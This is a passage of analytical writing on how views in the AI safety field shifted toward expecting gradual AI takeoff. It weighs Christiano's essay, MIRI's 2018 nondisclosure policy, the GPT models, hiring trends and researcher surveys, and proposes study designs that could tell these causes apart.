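**Christiano's essay.** Around 2021, a LessWrong commenter estimated that gradual takeoff had gone from a minority to a majority position on the site, though not an overwhelming one, and gave Christiano most of the credit. This is one person's impression, but it fits what Kokotajlo heard in 2019, when people defended gradual takeoff by citing Christiano, not Shah.

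According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the essay revisited some of Hanson's old arguments and added others. The researcher who remembered a large shift did not think new evidence could fully explain it, because many of the arguments for continuous progress could have appeared more than a decade earlier, and some had. An argument that fails to catch on in 2008 but succeeds in 2018 may have benefited from a better author, a readier audience or better distribution. The essay and the channels could therefore have worked together, in which case the change cannot be clearly attributed to one or the other.

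On 22 November 2018, a little over three weeks after the forum's full launch, Nate Soares announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

Soares gave several reasons. MIRI was trying to replace confused ideas about alignment with clear ones, and he thought its half-finished thoughts would be of little use to outsiders. Explaining them took time away from research. Researchers also reported thinking more freely in private, when they didn't have to consider what somebody might later do with an idea.

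He also feared that a good theory of alignment might help people build more powerful AI. He thought it would be safe to publish a result like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation but does nothing to speed it up. Probability theory, however, was central to the invention of modern machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell beforehand which kind of mathematics a given insight would resemble, so it preferred to wait to publish, perhaps for a very long time.

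In the announcement, MIRI also said it was not aiming at "influence, persuasion, or field-building", because it thought most work motivated by AGI safety was already of that kind. Soares encouraged researchers not to worry about making their ideas persuasive or easy to defend. One side of the takeoff debate had therefore largely stopped trying to persuade people, just as the Alignment Forum and the Alignment Newsletter made it easier to do so. Even a perfectly neutral newsletter editor would have had less and less from MIRI to summarise.

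This is a strong rival explanation for the general decline in MIRI's influence, but a weaker one where takeoff is concerned. The policy applied to research results and did not prevent MIRI's staff from writing more essays about takeoff. They had already been publishing little about takeoff in the months before the announcement. MIRI also remained visible. Four days after the announcement, its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) pointed readers to the *Embedded Agency* sequence, several new posts on alignment theory and two of Christiano's posts on decision theory.

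OpenAI's language models GPT-2, announced in February 2019, and GPT-3, released in mid-2020, showed that much larger versions of existing systems could do much more. Anyone could see this without a newsletter. This progress is good evidence for prosaic AGI but more ambiguous evidence for gradual takeoff. One writer who followed the models closely noted that GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had come out about a year apart and that each was significantly better than the last. He argued that takeoff would probably be fairly fast if progress continued like that. A participant in a later discussion thought the evidence was barely relevant to the old dispute, because the period of explosive growth that Christiano defined had not yet begun.

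Surveys of machine-learning researchers give some idea of how much GPT-2 and GPT-3 impressed people outside the safety field. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported preliminary results from a survey that closely copied one from 2016. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines that could do roughly every human task by 2059, only two years earlier than the 2016 survey's date of 2061, even though both models had appeared in between.

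Researchers repeated the survey in autumn 2023, when ChatGPT had come out since the previous one, and the 2,778 respondents gave forecasts one to five decades earlier, depending on the question. This change of opinion was much larger than any attributed to the newsletter, and it happened in about a year, after the newsletter had stopped. It shows that visible progress can change expert opinion very quickly, and that progress as impressive as GPT-3 might hardly change it. But both surveys measured when people expected advanced AI, and someone can expect it sooner without changing their mind about how abruptly it will arrive. Safety researchers may also have reacted earlier, because they were following language models more closely than the average conference author.

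Hiring can raise the share of researchers who expect gradual takeoff even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 30 of whom expect gradual takeoff, and then gains 200 newcomers, 140 of whom expect it. The share rises from 30% to 57% (170 of 300).

The field grew a great deal. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) lists Anthropic, an AI company that started in May 2021, as having perhaps 35 technical staff. If Shah's guess for 2019 was right, that is equal to between a sixth and a third of the whole field in 2019. ARC, Christiano's research group, started in April 2021 and had three researchers. But these organisations started too late to explain a shift that people were already describing in 2019 and 2020. The relevant hiring for that period would be at OpenAI, DeepMind and university groups such as CHAI.

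The participant who doubted that there had been a large shift thought the apparent shift came mostly from the arrival of a younger generation with machine-learning backgrounds, who tended to agree more with Christiano than with MIRI. He gave Shah and Adam Gleave as examples. Shah replied that neither of them had such a background. He had been working on programming languages and Gleave on distributed systems, and Christiano had done his doctorate in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that all three had chosen machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. The participant accepted the correction and added that he had a background in pure mathematics and had long been sceptical of MIRI's research.

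Shah replied that the cause ran the other way in at least a few important cases. These people disagreed with MIRI first, and that led them to work in machine learning. Shah's own views on this were therefore partly in place before he started the newsletter.

The effects of hiring and of the channels also partly overlap. A newcomer who reads the newsletter for two years before taking a job at a laboratory arrives with a view of takeoff and counts as a new hire, not as somebody who changed their mind. Because so many newcomers had used the newsletter by 2022, this is probably the most plausible way it could have had a sizeable effect. It is also the hardest to detect, because nobody asked these people for their opinions before they joined.

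### Independent studies

Two studies from 2022 look relevant to the question, although neither was designed to answer it.

In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 forum posts and 707 academic preprints on alignment. They grouped the documents by similarity of text, without choosing the topics in advance, and got five clusters. Most of the theoretical work was on the forum, while most of the applied work was in the preprints.

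This counts against the simplest version of the charge, that the Alignment Forum turned people into gradualists by exposing them to applied machine learning. Someone who read only the forum would have read more theory than someone who read only preprints. But the method can't show which side a post took, because essays for and against abrupt takeoff use most of the same words and would probably land in the same cluster. Changes in cluster size over time would also be hard to interpret, because MIRI's new policy would shrink the theoretical share regardless of what readers believed.

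Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, studied persuasion more directly, but among outsiders. They showed short introductions to AI safety to 28 randomly selected authors from three major machine-learning conferences in 2021. Participants rated each introduction from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers and complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and a focus on existential risk.

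In Gates and Burns's ranking, researchers liked Jacob Steinhardt's series *More is Different for AI* best, followed by talks or essays by Vael Gates and Sam Bowman. Pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith were the least popular, although effective altruists tended to like them.

With only 28 people, a gap of half a point between the average ratings of two readings could easily be chance. If the differences between each person's two ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the standard error would be nearly 0.3 points. Several commenters made the more basic objection that Gates and Burns had measured whether people liked a text, not whether it changed their minds. Steinhardt's posts may have been popular partly because they contained little about AI risk. One commenter suggested replacing the question about agreement with one about how far the reader had changed their mind.

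The study still suggests why a newsletter like Shah's might appeal to researchers trained in machine learning. It was technical, its author worked in the field, and it mostly discussed particular papers. But the result is not specific to takeoff. The theme of the winning series was that larger systems can behave in qualitatively new ways, which gives little reason to assume a smooth takeoff.

In a larger study in February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI, 92 of them chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is far more than one would expect from an email that half of its recipients don't open. A conversation lets people raise their own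 objections. In the 2022 survey of resources, people working on alignment also rated conversations with other researchers among the most useful things they had tried. If talking is this effective at changing minds, offices and conferences could have done more than either channel to spread gradualism. But the 51% is self-reported, the study had no comparison group, and a lasting effect may still be small.

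Later interviews suggest that dissatisfaction with theory lasted. Participants in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) disagreed about the movement's mistakes, but one of the most common answers was that it had relied too much on overly theoretical argument. By then they had seen ChatGPT, years of hiring and MIRI's long silence, so their answers are consistent with every explanation in the table.

### How to separate the explanations

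The most direct test would have been a panel survey, which asks the same people the same question several times. Every six months from early 2018, an organiser would have asked safety researchers for their probability of a gradual takeoff, using Christiano's growth definition, and recorded whether they read the newsletter, the forum, the essay or MIRI's posts. If newsletter readers went from 30% to 60% while similar non-readers went from 30% to 50%, the newsletter could account for about 10 of the readers' 30 points. Causes that affected both groups would account for the other 20. Newcomers would need separate figures, starting from when they first showed an interest in the field.

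The field may have been too small for this test to work well. Suppose individual changes of view have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, the organiser would need about 100 readers and 100 non-readers, and Shah's highest estimate for the whole field was 200 people. If nearly everyone read the newsletter, there might have been only 20 non-readers to compare with 100 readers, and the test would reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. The non-readers might also have been unusual. For example, they might have ignored the newsletter because they disliked Shah's views.

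Random assignment would solve that last problem. Shah's script built each email from a spreadsheet, so it could probably have sent half the subscribers a version without the opinions, and he could have asked both halves about takeoff a few months later. But only 66 people answered his 2021 survey. With 33 responses in each group, he would again need a difference of about 17 points to detect an effect, and a few paragraphs of opinion probably wouldn't change views that much.

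Some evidence may still be recoverable. Seven weeks in 2018 account for 520 of the first 889 subscriptions. In one of them, 112 people subscribed after Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, listed his favourite newsletters in a tweet on 23 July. They joined because of his recommendation, and probably not because they were changing their minds about takeoff at the time. Anyone with access to the subscriber records could, with the subscribers' permission, compare what these people wrote about takeoff before and after that date, though many of them may never have written about it.

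Another approach is to look for copied mistakes, as scholars do to work out which manuscript a scribe copied from. Issue 80 gave Christiano's 10% figure as his estimate for "AI risk", but in the interview he limited it to systems that aren't trying to do what people want. Someone who later repeated the broader version, especially with other details from the same issue, probably got it from the newsletter or one of its readers, while someone who gave the narrower version had probably gone to the interview. A search of dated posts and comments could show how often each version appeared. This would show which source people were using, though not whether the figure persuaded them.

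Relevant unpublished survey data may also exist. In the LessWrong discussion where a commenter credited Christiano with the shift, another participant said he knew a group that had surveyed people with permission to post on the Alignment Forum but had not yet released an analysis. If the group asked about takeoff and kept the respondents' names, someone could ask the same people the same question today.
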